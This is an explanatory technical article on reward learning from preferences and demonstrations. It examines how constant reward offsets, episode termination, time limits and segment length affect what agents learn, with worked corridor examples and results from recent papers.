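The last row tests the method of Christiano and colleagues, with a computer comparing segments by their true rewards. All segments had the same length and every step had the same reward, so every pair was a tie and the answers contained no information. Freire and colleagues explain that the agent kept its randomly initialised reward throughout training. In some runs that reward happened to have the right sign.

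### Termination bias in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have known about the problem in imitation learning since at least 2018, but they still run into it. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) compared reward formulas on simulated robots and on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. AIRL's formula did slightly better than GAIL's always-positive one on the robots, where every episode lasted 1,000 steps. Both AIRL's formula and log D did poorly on MinAtar, where episodes could end early. Chirra and colleagues think mostly negative rewards taught the agents to end their games.

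They then had a language model propose new formulas and kept those whose agents behaved most like the expert. With x = log D − log(1 − D), the winner was

0.5 × logistic(x) × (tanh(x) + 1).

This always lies between 0 and 1. For a step with x = −2, typical of almost random play, the reward is 0.002, compared with 0.13 under GAIL's always-positive formula. The agent therefore gets almost no reward for staying in the game until it begins to resemble the expert. But a step that the classifier cannot tell from the expert's still gets 0.25, so the formula retains a survival bonus. Chirra and colleagues ran the search on Space Invaders, where staying alive is part of playing well, so the search would not have penalised this bonus.

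A related mistake occurs in methods that estimate an agent's chance of reaching a goal. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) finds that one established method overestimates this chance because it leaves out the future the agent loses when a failure ends the episode.

Researchers in driving simulation have made the constant an explicit setting. In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) use AIRL's formula to train simulated road users to imitate recorded traffic. A vehicle's episode ends when it collides or leaves the road. Because the average reward is usually negative, vehicles often learn to end their episodes as fast as possible. In earlier work, the same group added 5 to every reward to prevent this.

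A fixed number has a drawback here. A better classifier gives the agent lower rewards, so the same added 5 leaves less incentive to avoid a crash. The new method recalculates the offset in every round of training:

offset = target average − current average.

This normalises the mean in the usual way, but to a target above zero. It reduced an earlier model's collision rate from 1.09% to 0.67% on one dataset and from 1.38% to 0.70% on another. The average distance from the real vehicle's final position hardly changed on the first dataset, but rose from 8.5 to 9.1 metres on the second.

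Because a crash shortens the episode here, adding a positive constant can change the optimal behaviour. Konstantinidis and colleagues say the constant encourages survival without doing so, which would be true if all episodes had the same length. In their tests, higher targets generally made the vehicles safer, while the position error first fell and then rose as the vehicles began to favour survival over realism.

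Copying the recorded actions requires no reward, so it avoids the constant offset, but small errors accumulate. On the first dataset, a network trained this way had a collision rate of 14.7%, compared with 0.4% for the same kind of network trained with the adaptive offset.

The researchers tried 20 targets, from 1 to 39, compared the results with recorded traffic, and chose 9 for the first dataset and 33 for the second. The demonstrations helped the researchers set the constant, but only because they searched for it outside the learning algorithm.

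## Should every episode be forced to the same length?

The remedies so far are attempts to find the right constant. Another option is to change the task so that the constant no longer matters. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 by removing every way an agent could affect the length of an episode.

In the standard versions of their robot tasks, an episode ends when certain measurements leave an allowed range, for example because the robot has fallen over. The researchers instead let the episode continue and applied a penalty. The agent could not observe this penalty and had to learn it from the comparisons.

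In the Atari games, the agent was not told when it lost a life or when a game ended. The game still restarted, but to the agent this looked like the next step of a single endless episode. When a computer answered the comparisons in place of a person, it counted a penalty for each ending in every game except Pong. Pong probably needs no penalty because conceding a point already lowers the score by 1. In many other games, dying doesn't lower the score, so without a penalty an agent would have little reason to avoid it. It might even gain by dying if points are easier to win at the start of the game.

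Christiano and colleagues made these changes because a termination rule reveals information about the task, and they wanted human feedback to be the agent's only guidance. If falling ends an episode and most rewards are positive, an agent learns to stay upright even if nobody has expressed a preference about falling. They note separately, when explaining normalisation, that comparisons leave the position of the rewards underdetermined.

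Once the endings were removed, people had to supply the information those endings had carried. For the four-legged Ant, the researchers asked them to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. Training on their answers worked significantly better than training on the computer's answers, apparently because of this instruction.

Giving every episode the same length also makes a constant reward offset harmless, because the agent can no longer gain or lose reward by changing the length of an episode. Setting the mean reward to zero therefore cannot change the best policy in these tasks, though it can make an agent in a corridor wait forever when episode length varies. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers often force tasks to have a fixed horizon partly because the partial-return model performs badly in tasks without one.

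Fixing the episode length still leaves the constant unknown. A corridor agent could learn the right behaviour in 100-step episodes from rewards that are all 2.1 too high. If somebody later used the same rewards in a corridor where episodes can end, the agent would wait forever.

### A single bit

The *imitation* documentation argues for fixed horizons on a page with the warning "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful". People design termination rules by hand for a particular task, so the rules contain a good deal of information about the reward. In Cart Pole and Mountain Car, they contain nearly all of it. Any positive constant reward gives the agent a reason to balance the pole, and any negative one gives it a reason to drive up the hill, so a reward-learning method needs to learn only one bit, the sign of the reward.

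A method that chose the sign by coin toss would therefore find the right objective half the time. A method's success in these tasks is weak evidence that it would work in tasks where termination reveals less about the objective.

Some methods, such as adversarial imitation, don't depend on chance for the sign of their rewards, because they have a built-in bias towards one sign. According to the documentation, correcting this bias, as Kostrikov and colleagues did, makes comparisons between algorithms fairer. But the termination rule still leaks information about the reward, and all the algorithms can then exploit it equally well.

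The imitation library therefore blocks training on variable-horizon tasks unless the user changes a setting. According to *Preference Comparisons*, the reference page for its version of Christiano and colleagues' method, the program stops with an error if it detects episodes of different lengths. The same check applies to the adversarial methods GAIL and AIRL.

The check examines the episodes that occur, not the rules of the task. An untrained Mountain Car agent hardly ever reaches the top, so its first episodes may all run to the time limit. The error would then appear only after the first success.

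The documentation accepts three reasons for switching the check off:

- A researcher may want to study the bias itself, for example by comparing fixed and variable horizons.
- A programmer may want to test that the code still runs on tasks of this kind.
- The termination rule may be trivial compared with the behaviour to be learned, as when a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends if it falls over. Researchers should then disclose the rule prominently.

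The library also exempts behavioural cloning, which copies recorded actions, and DAgger, which collects an expert's actions for the states the agent reaches. Both learn from individual steps, so they can't exploit episode length.

A fixed length can also let people ask for behaviour that the original termination rule would have cut off. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) built a version of Cart Pole in which every episode lasts 200 steps, even if the pole swings below the track. They recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions and used comparisons to teach three behaviours: balancing the pole, spinning it clockwise and spinning it anticlockwise.

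| Behaviour | Steps out of 200 in the random recordings | Steps out of 200 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

The usual rule would have ended each episode as soon as the pole tipped too far, so nobody could have taught the agent to spin it.

### What comes after the end?

Many real tasks end, for example when a van delivers its parcel or a robot breaks. To give such episodes a fixed length, a researcher has to add timesteps after the ending.

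The simplest choice is to let the agent rest until the time is up, but this wastes data. The *imitation* documentation acknowledges that a variable horizon tends to speed up training, because a larger share of the agent's steps still affects the reward. In the three-cell corridor, an agent that goes straight to the goal and rests until step 100 spends 97% of its time resting. If a program picked pairs of two-step segments at random from such episodes, 94% of the pairs would show the agent at rest in both segments.

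Sending the agent back to the start avoids this waste, but it can change which policy is best. In the corridor with 16 cells, the designer's step penalty makes the pit slightly better than the goal. The table gives the total true reward over 100 steps for different choices of what follows an ending.

| What follows | Walk to the goal | Jump into the pit | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rests, with a reward of 0 per step | −11 | −10 | −100 |
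| The agent returns to cell 1 and repeats the behaviour | −70 | −1,000 | −100 |
| The agent rests at the goal, but a pit costs 10 at every remaining step | −11 | −1,000 | −100 |

Adding the same offset to every step, including resting steps, raises all these numbers equally, so it cannot change the best policy in any of the three versions. But the best policy still differs between versions. It is to jump if the agent rests afterwards, and to walk to the goal in the other two.

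Christiano and colleagues' Atari games resemble the version that starts again, and their robot tasks resemble the version with a continuing penalty. Both changes are reasonable, but each depends on a judgement about how bad failure is and what the remaining time is worth. In a task that can end, the constant in the reward encodes part of that judgement. After the conversion to a fixed length, the researcher makes that judgement when writing the environment's rules.

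Knox and colleagues' complaint about unstated assumptions applies here too. A paper that converts a task to a fixed length should state what happens after the original task ends and what reward the agent gets during that time. If it does, a fixed horizon seems the better default for testing whether an algorithm can learn from comparisons, because it removes a large hint. It is less useful for training an agent that must decide when to finish.

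### When a time limit looks like an ending

If all episodes have the same length, they all end by truncation. Any mistake in handling time limits then affects every episode.

Pardo and colleagues describe a common one. After every step, many algorithms move their estimate of a state's value towards a target:

target = reward + γ × (estimated value of the next state).

Only a termination should remove the second term, but some programs also drop it at a time limit.

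Treating a time limit as a termination can make an offset matter again, even when all episodes are equally long. Suppose an agent moves between two equally good rooms, A and B, and earns c at every step. It spends the first five steps of each 10-step episode in A and the last five in B, and it can't observe how many steps have passed. With γ = 0.99, the correct value is 100c in both rooms. If the program treats the limit as a termination, one in five steps in B appears to end the task, but no step in A does. The estimated values are then 9.4c for A and 4.8c for B.

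B looks worse than A if c is positive and better if c is negative, so the agent would learn to avoid or seek out whichever room it happened to be in when time ran out.

Pardo and colleagues tried two ways of handling a time limit with the Hopper, and both fix this. The program can keep the second term at the limit, or it can show the agent how much time remains. When the agent can see the time remaining, an offset adds the same amount to the value of every state with the same time left, so it no longer favours either room.

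Agents trained with the second term reached far more targets than those trained without it in a task with no natural ending, where a simulated ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps and test episodes lasted 1,000.

The repair also helped an agent that learned from stored experience in a grid where each step carried a penalty of 1 and episodes stopped after 200 steps. The agent learned much faster with the repair, and the size of the store hardly mattered. Without it, performance fell quickly as the store size increased. Pardo and colleagues explain that the places where time runs out change as the agent's behaviour changes, so old records become misleading.

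In another experiment, a Hopper trained without discounting and without either repair learned to stay in place and collect its survival bonus. None of these experiments varied the offset, so they show the harm caused by the mistake but not how much of that harm an offset would cause.

### Training with the wrong reward on purpose

If a termination rule can replace much of the reward, some benchmarks may hardly need a reward at all. Shin and colleagues tested this in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded steps. They used 17 data sets from D4RL, a popular collection of such recordings, and trained on each with the true rewards, with every reward set to zero, and with every reward set to the average.

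The published scores come from AWR, an algorithm that copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out well. By the paper's measure, the loss from having no useful reward was below 20% on 12 of the 17 data sets. On six of them, using the average reward gave a higher score than using the true rewards.

Shin and colleagues also trained policies on rewards learned from comparisons, which a computer answered using the true rewards. The next table shows four of the results on a scale where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the score of a policy trained on the true rewards. "Medium" recordings of the two robots come from a partly trained agent.

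| Data set | Learned from comparisons | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 93.6 | 103.6 | 83.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 103.0 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Small maze | 93.5 | 12.8 | 10.0 |
| Medium maze | 86.4 | −15.9 | −11.5 |

On Hopper, a constant reward did better than the 93.6 achieved with the comparisons, so that high score doesn't show that the agent learned much from them. The comparisons clearly mattered in the mazes, where the recordings include journeys to many different places.

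On all five Hopper data sets, a constant reward equal to the average reward scored higher than a constant of zero. On recordings of random actions, for example, the average scored 129.8 and zero scored 29.1. The Hopper's average reward is positive because it includes the survival bonus, so giving it at every step rewards the robot for staying up. Neither constant was consistently better with HalfCheetah, whose episodes all have the same length. We would expect this pattern if the termination rule reveals the task, although each score is an average of only three runs.

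Zero rewards can work because AWR then weights every recorded action equally and so copies the data, which is enough if the recordings come from an expert. Shin and colleagues recommend testing reward learning on data that are random or cover several tasks. They kept five of the 17 data sets: the two mazes, a traffic simulation, random HalfCheetah recordings and a kitchen task. The kitchen task is a marginal choice, since its rounded score was 0.3 both with true rewards and with zero rewards.

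### The survival instinct

An agent trained on wrong rewards sometimes does much better than the behaviour in its data, which copying that behaviour can't explain. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) studied this with about 16,000 trained agents, replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1.

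These are the scores for ATAC, one of their five algorithms, on a scale where an expert gets about 100:

| Data set | Copying the data | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, varied data | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

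The most surprising result came from negating the rewards in the medium Hopper data. Negation penalizes the agent for staying up and for moving forward, so an agent that learned by trial and error should fall over as soon as it could. The agent trained on the recordings stayed up for 998 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 457 in the recordings themselves.

Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism. An offline agent can't find out what an unfamiliar action would lead to, so most offline algorithms treat the outcome as bad. ATAC's settings let an action's estimated value fall to twice the worst return that the recorded rewards could produce. If the worst recorded reward is −1 and γ = 0.99, receiving it forever gives a return of −100, but an unfamiliar action can get a value as low as −200. A negative offset lowers both numbers, so the unfamiliar action can still have the lower value.

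Li and colleagues call the result a survival instinct, a tendency to stay in situations that the data cover. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward it receives, subject to staying within those situations.

Staying within the recordings helps only if they favor good behavior. In the medium Hopper recordings, a fall ends the episode, so the longest episodes have the highest scores, and an agent that tries to stay within the recordings learns to keep hopping. The varied Hopper data come from many policies and include many ways to stay upright, some of them poor, so the agent needs the reward to choose among them. HalfCheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, and agents trained there with wrong rewards usually did no better than agents that copied the recordings. With the mixture of medium and expert data, they did much worse.

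When Li and colleagues trained with wrong rewards, they removed the recorded steps in which a Hopper or Walker2d fell, because an agent could otherwise fall over and still stay within the data. Since a fall ends the episode, an agent with negative rewards could have stopped its losses by falling. Removing these steps therefore removed the usual way a negative constant does harm, which limits what the results show about the constant.

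As a check, they trained with the true rewards and the falls removed. ATAC's results were similar to before, but some other algorithms did much worse. IQL's score on the medium Walker2d data, for example, dropped from 78.4 to 39.3. This check does not show how negated rewards would have performed with the falls included.

In the original robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, every episode lasts 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeds. Li and colleagues changed the tasks so that an episode ended when the arm succeeded, while failed attempts continued until time ran out. With negated rewards, each step before success earned between 0 and 1, so the agent had an incentive to delay success, like a corridor agent with too high an offset.

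ATAC nevertheless succeeded in 81% of trials on a target-reaching task, compared with 86% when it had the true rewards and 59% for copying the data. A recording that runs out of time doesn't show what would come next, so a pessimistic agent prefers the known ending. Li and colleagues note that the original tasks, which don't have this ending, generally lack the helpful bias.

Pessimism can therefore protect an offline agent from a wrong constant if the data have the right bias, but it can also hide the error from researchers. A preference method might wrongly learn a negative reward for ordinary steps and still produce a Hopper that stays upright. An agent that later learned from the same rewards by trial and error could learn to fall, because ending the episode early would give it a higher return.

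Li and colleagues recommend training each offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true ones, to measure how much of its success comes from the data. For a preference method, it would make sense to include both a positive and a negative constant reward, and to leave the terminations in the data.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these data sets to test preference methods. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses eight from D4RL: four of moving robots, two of a robot in a kitchen and two of a robot hand. It reports the trained policy's return and the correlation between learned and true rewards. The correlation can't reveal a wrong offset, because adding a constant to every reward leaves it unchanged. The return may not reveal one either, if the agent would have stayed upright with almost any reward.

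*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several methods on 12 D4RL tasks. The methods' reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but the resulting policies performed about equally well. The paper notes that earlier research also found only a loose connection between reward model accuracy and policy quality, and leaves the reasons to future work. The survival instinct is one possible reason, and training on a constant reward would be a simple way to test it.

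Some researchers in the field know of the finding. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, cites Li and colleagues. Others, such as Assmus and colleagues in their work on SP3O, avoid the problem by leaving out tasks that often end early. This keeps the termination rule from helping the agent, but the results provide no evidence about tasks in which the agent has to decide when to stop.

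## How long should the compared segments be?

A constant reward offset cancels at any segment length, as long as both segments in a pair have the same number of steps, so changing the length doesn't reveal it. Length still matters because some lengths hide other features of the reward, and because it affects how much a program can learn from an hour of a person's comparisons.

### A pattern that even lengths hide

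Suppose the corridor agent can no longer wait and has to move left or right at every step. Add d to the reward of every step that starts in an odd-numbered cell, and subtract d from the reward of every step that starts in an even-numbered cell. Each move takes the agent from an odd cell to an even one or the other way round, so the additions and subtractions alternate. A segment with an even number of steps contains equally many of both, and its partial return stays the same. With d = 3, for example:

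| Two-step segment | True rewards | Rewards with the pattern | Partial return in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 to cell 2 to cell 3 | −1, −1 | 2, −4 | −2 |
| Cell 2 to cell 3 to the goal | −1, 4 | −4, 7 | 3 |
| Cell 2 to cell 1 to the pit | −1, −10 | −4, −7 | −11 |

Three-step segments do reveal the pattern. A segment that starts in an odd cell gains d and one that starts in an even cell loses d, so the difference between them changes by 2d. A program could therefore reveal d by showing people some pairs of two-step segments and some pairs of three-step segments, but the constant c would still cancel within every pair. Waiting would reveal d too, because two waits in cell 1 gain 2d.

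The pattern is much less dangerous than a constant offset. Over a whole episode, the alternating amounts add up to d, 0 or −d, however long the episode lasts. Unlike a constant offset, the pattern can't make it worthwhile for the agent to keep delaying the end, because every extra pair of steps still lowers the agent's total reward by 2.

In the three-cell corridor, the pattern does no harm. Every route from cell 1 to the goal or the pit has an odd number of steps, so every finished episode gains d. With four cells, the goal is an even number of steps from cell 1 and the pit is an odd number, so only episodes that end in the pit gain d. Before d is added, the direct route to the goal returns 1 and the pit returns −10, so the pit becomes the better choice only when d exceeds 11.

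If people discount within a segment, the second step counts slightly less than the first, so the cancellation is no longer exact. But with γ = 0.99, the pattern changes the value of a two-step segment by only 0.01d, and detecting a difference that small would take a huge number of answers.

### Tasks that defeat any fixed length

The alternating pattern depends on the layout of the corridor. Knox and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed segment length, there is a task in which the best policy cannot be determined from the answers of people who always choose the segment with the higher partial return.

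When the compared segments are one step long, two reward functions can lead to the same preferences but have different best policies. For example, an agent can end the episode at once for a reward of −10, or take a two-step route on which both steps have the same reward. If each step on the route earns −4, the route returns −8 and is the better choice. If each earns −6, it returns −12 and is the worse choice. In both cases, people prefer a step on the route to the step that earns −10, and consider the two steps on the route equally good.

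Two-step segments would settle this case, but they wouldn't settle one with a three-step route whose steps each earn either −3 or −4. For any segment length, a route one step longer is enough to cause the same problem. Logistic noise in the answers helps here, but segments that terminate early and end in rest don't.

### What single steps hide about discounting

Single-step segments also provide no information about the discount factor, because discounting starts with a segment's second step. Knox and colleagues list this as a separate way the partial-return model fails to identify the best policy.

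In the 16-cell corridor, the better policy depends on the discount factor γ. Without discounting, the agent should jump into the pit, which returns −10. With γ = 0.9, it should walk to the goal, which returns about −7.1 because discounting shrinks the later step penalties. Someone who knew the exact reward of every step would still need to know γ to choose between the two policies.

With longer segments, the order of events affects people's answers, so the answers contain some information about γ. Knox and colleagues doubt that researchers should simply assume γ is below 1 when fitting the reward, because psychologists and economists have found that people don't usually discount by a fixed factor per step.

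### What a longer clip adds

A longer clip gives the viewer context. A single frame of a walking robot may not show whether it is about to fall or recovering from a stumble, while a second of video usually does.

A longer clip is also more likely to contain an event worth judging. In Atari games, many steps earn no points, and a computer that judges by score treats two clips without points as a tie. Christiano and colleagues say that ties never made up a large majority of their data because they compared clips rather than single states. If each step had an independent 1-in-50 chance of scoring a point, 4% of pairs of single steps would contain a point, compared with 64% of pairs of 25-step clips.

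Short clips also waste the viewer's time if each decision takes a while regardless of the clip's length. Suppose a person needs 2 seconds to decide, and the two clips play one after the other at 25 steps per second:

| Steps per clip | Seconds per answer | Answers per hour | Steps viewed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1,731 | 3,462 |
| 25 | 4 | 900 | 45,000 |
| 250 | 22 | 164 | 81,818 |

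In these invented figures, lengthening segments from 1 step to 25 halves the number of answers but shows the person 13 times as many steps. Lengthening them from 25 to 250 cuts the number of answers by more than four-fifths while less than doubling the number of steps shown. This fits Christiano and colleagues' finding that comparing short clips was nearly as fast as comparing single states and significantly more helpful.

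### What a longer clip blurs

From one answer, the program can learn which of two segments has the higher total score, but not which steps made it higher. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four ways of spreading the same total over a five-step segment. All four lead to the same predicted answer, although they give the individual steps very different scores. Longer segments allow more ways to spread the total, and the program needs overlapping segments to tell them apart. The alternating pattern is an extreme case in which no amount of overlap helps.

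Long segments can also make the answers too predictable. If one segment's reward is higher than another's by 1 at every step, people who follow the partial-return model prefer it 73% of the time when the segments last one step. With 25 steps, the difference in total reward is 25 and practically nobody chooses the other segment. The answers then show which segment is better but not by how much.

Assmus and colleagues had to allow for this when they simulated answers about whole episodes. They divided each difference in return by the number of steps and multiplied it by 10, so that a given difference in average reward produced the same probability at every length. Nobody knows whether real viewers adjust their judgement like this. If they do, the partial-return model overestimates viewers' certainty about long clips.

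### Long segments and the end of an episode

Longer segments more often run into the end of an episode. In a 1,000-step episode, 9.9% of the possible starting points are too close to the end for a complete 100-step segment, and 24.9% are too close for a complete 250-step segment. If the episode ends after 50 steps because the robot falls, 48% of the starting points are too close to the end for a complete 25-step segment.

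A program can discard these segments, but it then loses much of the evidence about how episodes end. With 25-step segments, the last step of an episode appears in only one complete segment, while a step in the middle appears in 25, so the fall or success that ended the episode is 25 times rarer in the data than an ordinary step. Episodes shorter than a segment disappear altogether. 25-step segments would never show a robot that falls after 20 steps, and four-step segments would never show the corridor agent taking the direct route from cell 1 to the goal.

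Padding the incomplete segments with resting steps preserves this evidence and can also reveal the constant, as the delivery-van experiment showed. How much the answers show about the constant's size then depends on the segment length. Suppose one k-step segment enters the goal at once and rests, while another waits k − 1 times and then enters. With an offset of c, the first segment's return is higher by (k − 1)(1 − c). With three steps and no offset, 88% of answers favour entering at once, and this percentage gives a rough estimate of the reward for an ordinary step. With 25 steps, the answers are practically unanimous, which shows that the reward is negative but gives little information about its size. The size matters when the agent has to choose between a long walk and a nearby pit.

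### Experiments with a fixed number of comparisons

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. The best length therefore depends on whether the number of answers or the amount of viewing is more limited.

Knox and colleagues varied the segment length from 1 to 20 steps in 30 randomly generated versions of the delivery task. A computer answered between 3 and 3,000 comparisons per task, either without mistakes or with logistic noise. For each number of comparisons, they ranked the lengths by how often the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well this ranking agreed with the order of the lengths. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings agree completely and averages 0 if they are unrelated.

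| Model that gave the answers and learned from them | Answers without noise | Noisy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-return model | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Regret model | 0.25 (not significant) | 0.47 |

Longer segments therefore helped the partial-return model. Knox and colleagues judge from their graphs that the improvement was large without noise and smaller with it. They suspect that, in general, preferences between longer segments cover more transitions but are harder to learn from.

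Two features of the experiment favour long segments. The number of comparisons was fixed, so a dataset of 20-step segments contained 20 times as many steps as a dataset of single steps. The longer segments must also have terminated early much more often, because they consisted of 20 random moves on grids that could be as small as 3 by 5 cells. A one-step segment can't end before its last step, so single-step comparisons contained no information about the constant.

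Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning the constant. The noise-free results for the regret model fit this explanation, since that model does not need segments that terminate early and gained little from longer ones. With noise, however, the regret model's correlation was almost as high as the partial-return model's, so learning the constant can't explain all of the improvement.

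In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested segment length on a version of HalfCheetah, where the constant has no effect because the horizon is fixed. They trained it to satisfy two simulated teachers, one that preferred fast running and one that preferred saving energy. Each teacher answered 300 comparisons between segments of 1, 35 or 50 steps.

The agents that learned from shorter segments improved faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 steps. Those that learned from 50-step segments overtook them and continued to improve. Choosing the pairs that the reward model was least certain about brought only a modest gain. The researchers conclude that the amount of behaviour each question covers matters more than which segments it shows.

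This experiment also fixed the number of questions, so each teacher judged 30,000 steps of behaviour with 50-step segments but only 600 with one-step segments. A person takes longer to judge the longer segments, while a computer can judge both equally fast. When two of the researchers acted as teachers, each answered 200 questions about 50-step segments in under 30 minutes, or less than 9 seconds per question. That seems an acceptable amount of time for the extra information, although the researchers knew the task and the method well and were probably faster than most people would be.

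### Scoring steps with a model trained on segments

Taranovic and colleagues instead kept the total amount of behaviour roughly constant by using more comparisons when the segments were shorter. For example, they used 10,000 pairs of 64-step segments and 20,000 pairs of 32-step segments. Their agents learned ten robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or pressing a button, from recorded behaviour only.

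In most methods, a program learns from comparisons of segments and then asks the fitted model to score individual steps. Taranovic and colleagues argue that this is where the blur does its damage, because the model has only ever had to get the totals right. Their own method, PAWS, also learns a score for each step, but uses only the sum over a segment. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving every action in a segment the same weight:

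weight = e^(total score of the segment / λ),

where λ controls how strongly the policy favours the best segments.

With one-step segments, PAWS and training on individual scores are identical. As the segments became longer, the policies trained on individual scores succeeded much less often, with most of the drop occurring by about 16 steps. PAWS's results stayed far more stable.

In a second test, the researchers fitted one model to 500 comparisons of 64-step segments and changed only the length of the segments used to train the policy:

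| Steps per segment when training the policy | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 | 78.2% |
| 32 | 75.8% |
| 16 | 69.9% |
| 8 | 64.3% |

The comparisons were the same in all four cases, so the decline must come from how the program used the fitted scores. Long clips may therefore be less of a problem for fitting the scores than for the training that follows.

However, the data probably favoured PAWS. The recordings came from four policies of different skill, so a segment tended to be good or bad throughout, and giving all its actions the same weight did little harm. Taranovic and colleagues expect that scoring individual steps would work better if good and bad actions alternated at random.

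Adding a constant c to every step's score doesn't change which actions the policy imitates in this method, because it multiplies the weight of every 64-step segment by the same factor, e^(64c/λ). The wrong constant therefore can't make the agent wait forever. But the method also can't learn that an episode should end sooner than in the recordings, because it only chooses among recorded segments.

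### A formula for the best length

Assmus and colleagues derive a formula for a fixed total amount of viewing. In their preference model, a person adds up the discounted rewards of all steps but the last, then adds an estimate of what the agent will earn from the last step onwards. This estimate may be wrong by up to ν. Discounting makes the error matter less in a long segment, because the last step lies further ahead. But the same amount of viewing covers fewer long segments, so their average is less reliable.

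If people view N steps before each update of the policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the policy's estimated value is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L × log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν.

L is the number of steps in a segment, γ is the discount factor and log is the natural logarithm. The first term is the sampling error, which grows with L, and the second is the error in judging the future, which shrinks with L. The formula assumes that each reward lies between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 a policy's value lies between 0 and 100.

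Take γ = 0.99, N = 100,000, δ = 0.05 and ν = 20:

| Steps per segment | Sampling error | Error in judging the future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| 25 | 3.0 | 15.7 | 18.8 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 13.5 |
| 230 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 11.2 |
| 400 | 12.1 | 0.4 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 19.2 |

The total is lowest at about 230 steps, but any length from 200 to 260 comes within 1% of the minimum. The budget matters much more. The best length rises to about 370 with a million steps of viewing, while with only 10,000 the sampling error grows so fast that single steps are best. Single steps are also best with the original budget if people can judge the future to within 5 instead of 20.

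These numbers are upper bounds on the error, and the actual error may be much smaller. The calculation treats the value of each segment as if the person had stated it, but the program has to estimate the difference in value between two segments from repeated yes-or-no answers. The formula also leaves out the difficulty of working out which steps earned a preference. The direction of these effects is therefore more reliable than the figure of 230.

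Assmus and colleagues used HalfCheetah, with episodes of 1,000 steps, to test the formula's prediction that the best segment length rises with the viewing budget. They compared eight lengths from 5 to 40 steps under six budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest, and averaged each result over 4,000 runs. The best length rose steadily with the budget. Their standard budget was 90,000 steps per update, close to the 100,000 in the example, but they did not try segments near 230 steps long.

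A computer gave all the answers, 50 for each pair. With 20-step segments and the standard budget, it gave 112,500 answers per update, or more than 11 million over the 100 updates of a full training run. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a great many answers. When people can give only a few hundred or a few thousand, the results are a reason to start with short clips and lengthen them only if viewers lack context.

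The preference model behind the formula also affects what comparisons could reveal about the constant. If people consider the future when judging segments, an offset adds more value to a segment after which the agent will continue for a long time than to one after which the episode soon ends. The offset would then not cancel, even between segments of equal length. The experiments could not show this because the researchers left out tasks that often end early and counted the same number of future steps for both segments in a pair.

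Giving the agent the sum of a segment's rewards, instead of a preference between segments, would remove the problem at any segment length. *Reinforcement learning with segment feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which the rewards arrive only at the end of each segment. If they arrive as a sum, two ordinary corridor steps give −2 without an offset and 2 with an offset of 2 per step, so a single segment is enough to tell the two reward functions apart.

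## Does the problem disappear if people judge decisions instead of summed reward?

The partial-return model counts only the reward inside each segment, so a constant offset cancels when the segments are equally long. The regret model assumes people also consider what the agent could have earned from the start of the segment and what it can still earn after the end. If the agent can affect how long the episode lasts, an offset changes those amounts and can change which segment people prefer.

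Knox and colleagues build the regret model from two quantities. V*(s) is the highest expected return the agent can get from state s onwards. Q*(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and makes the best possible choices after that. The difference between them is the optimal advantage:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

The best action in a state has an advantage of 0. Every worse action has a negative advantage, which measures how much return the agent gives up by taking it. The regret of a segment is the total return given up over its steps, or minus the sum of the advantages, and the model is

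P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A).

In the undiscounted corridor, the best possible returns from cells 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 3 and 4. In every cell, moving right has a regret of 0 and waiting has a regret of 1. Moving left has a regret of 2 from cell 2 or 3, and 12 from cell 1, where it leads into the pit. Waiting twice in cell 1 has a regret of 2, while walking from cell 1 to cell 3 has none. The regret model predicts that 88% of answers will favour the walk, whereas the partial-return model predicted an even split.

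### An offset in the corridor

Suppose a person compares two one-step segments that start in cell 3, one where the agent steps into the goal and one where it waits. With an offset of 2, the agent gains 1 from every wait, so without discounting its return could grow without limit. The table uses γ = 0.9 to keep the returns finite.

| Offset | Best possible return | Regret of entering | Regret of waiting | Predicted share who prefer entering |
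|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
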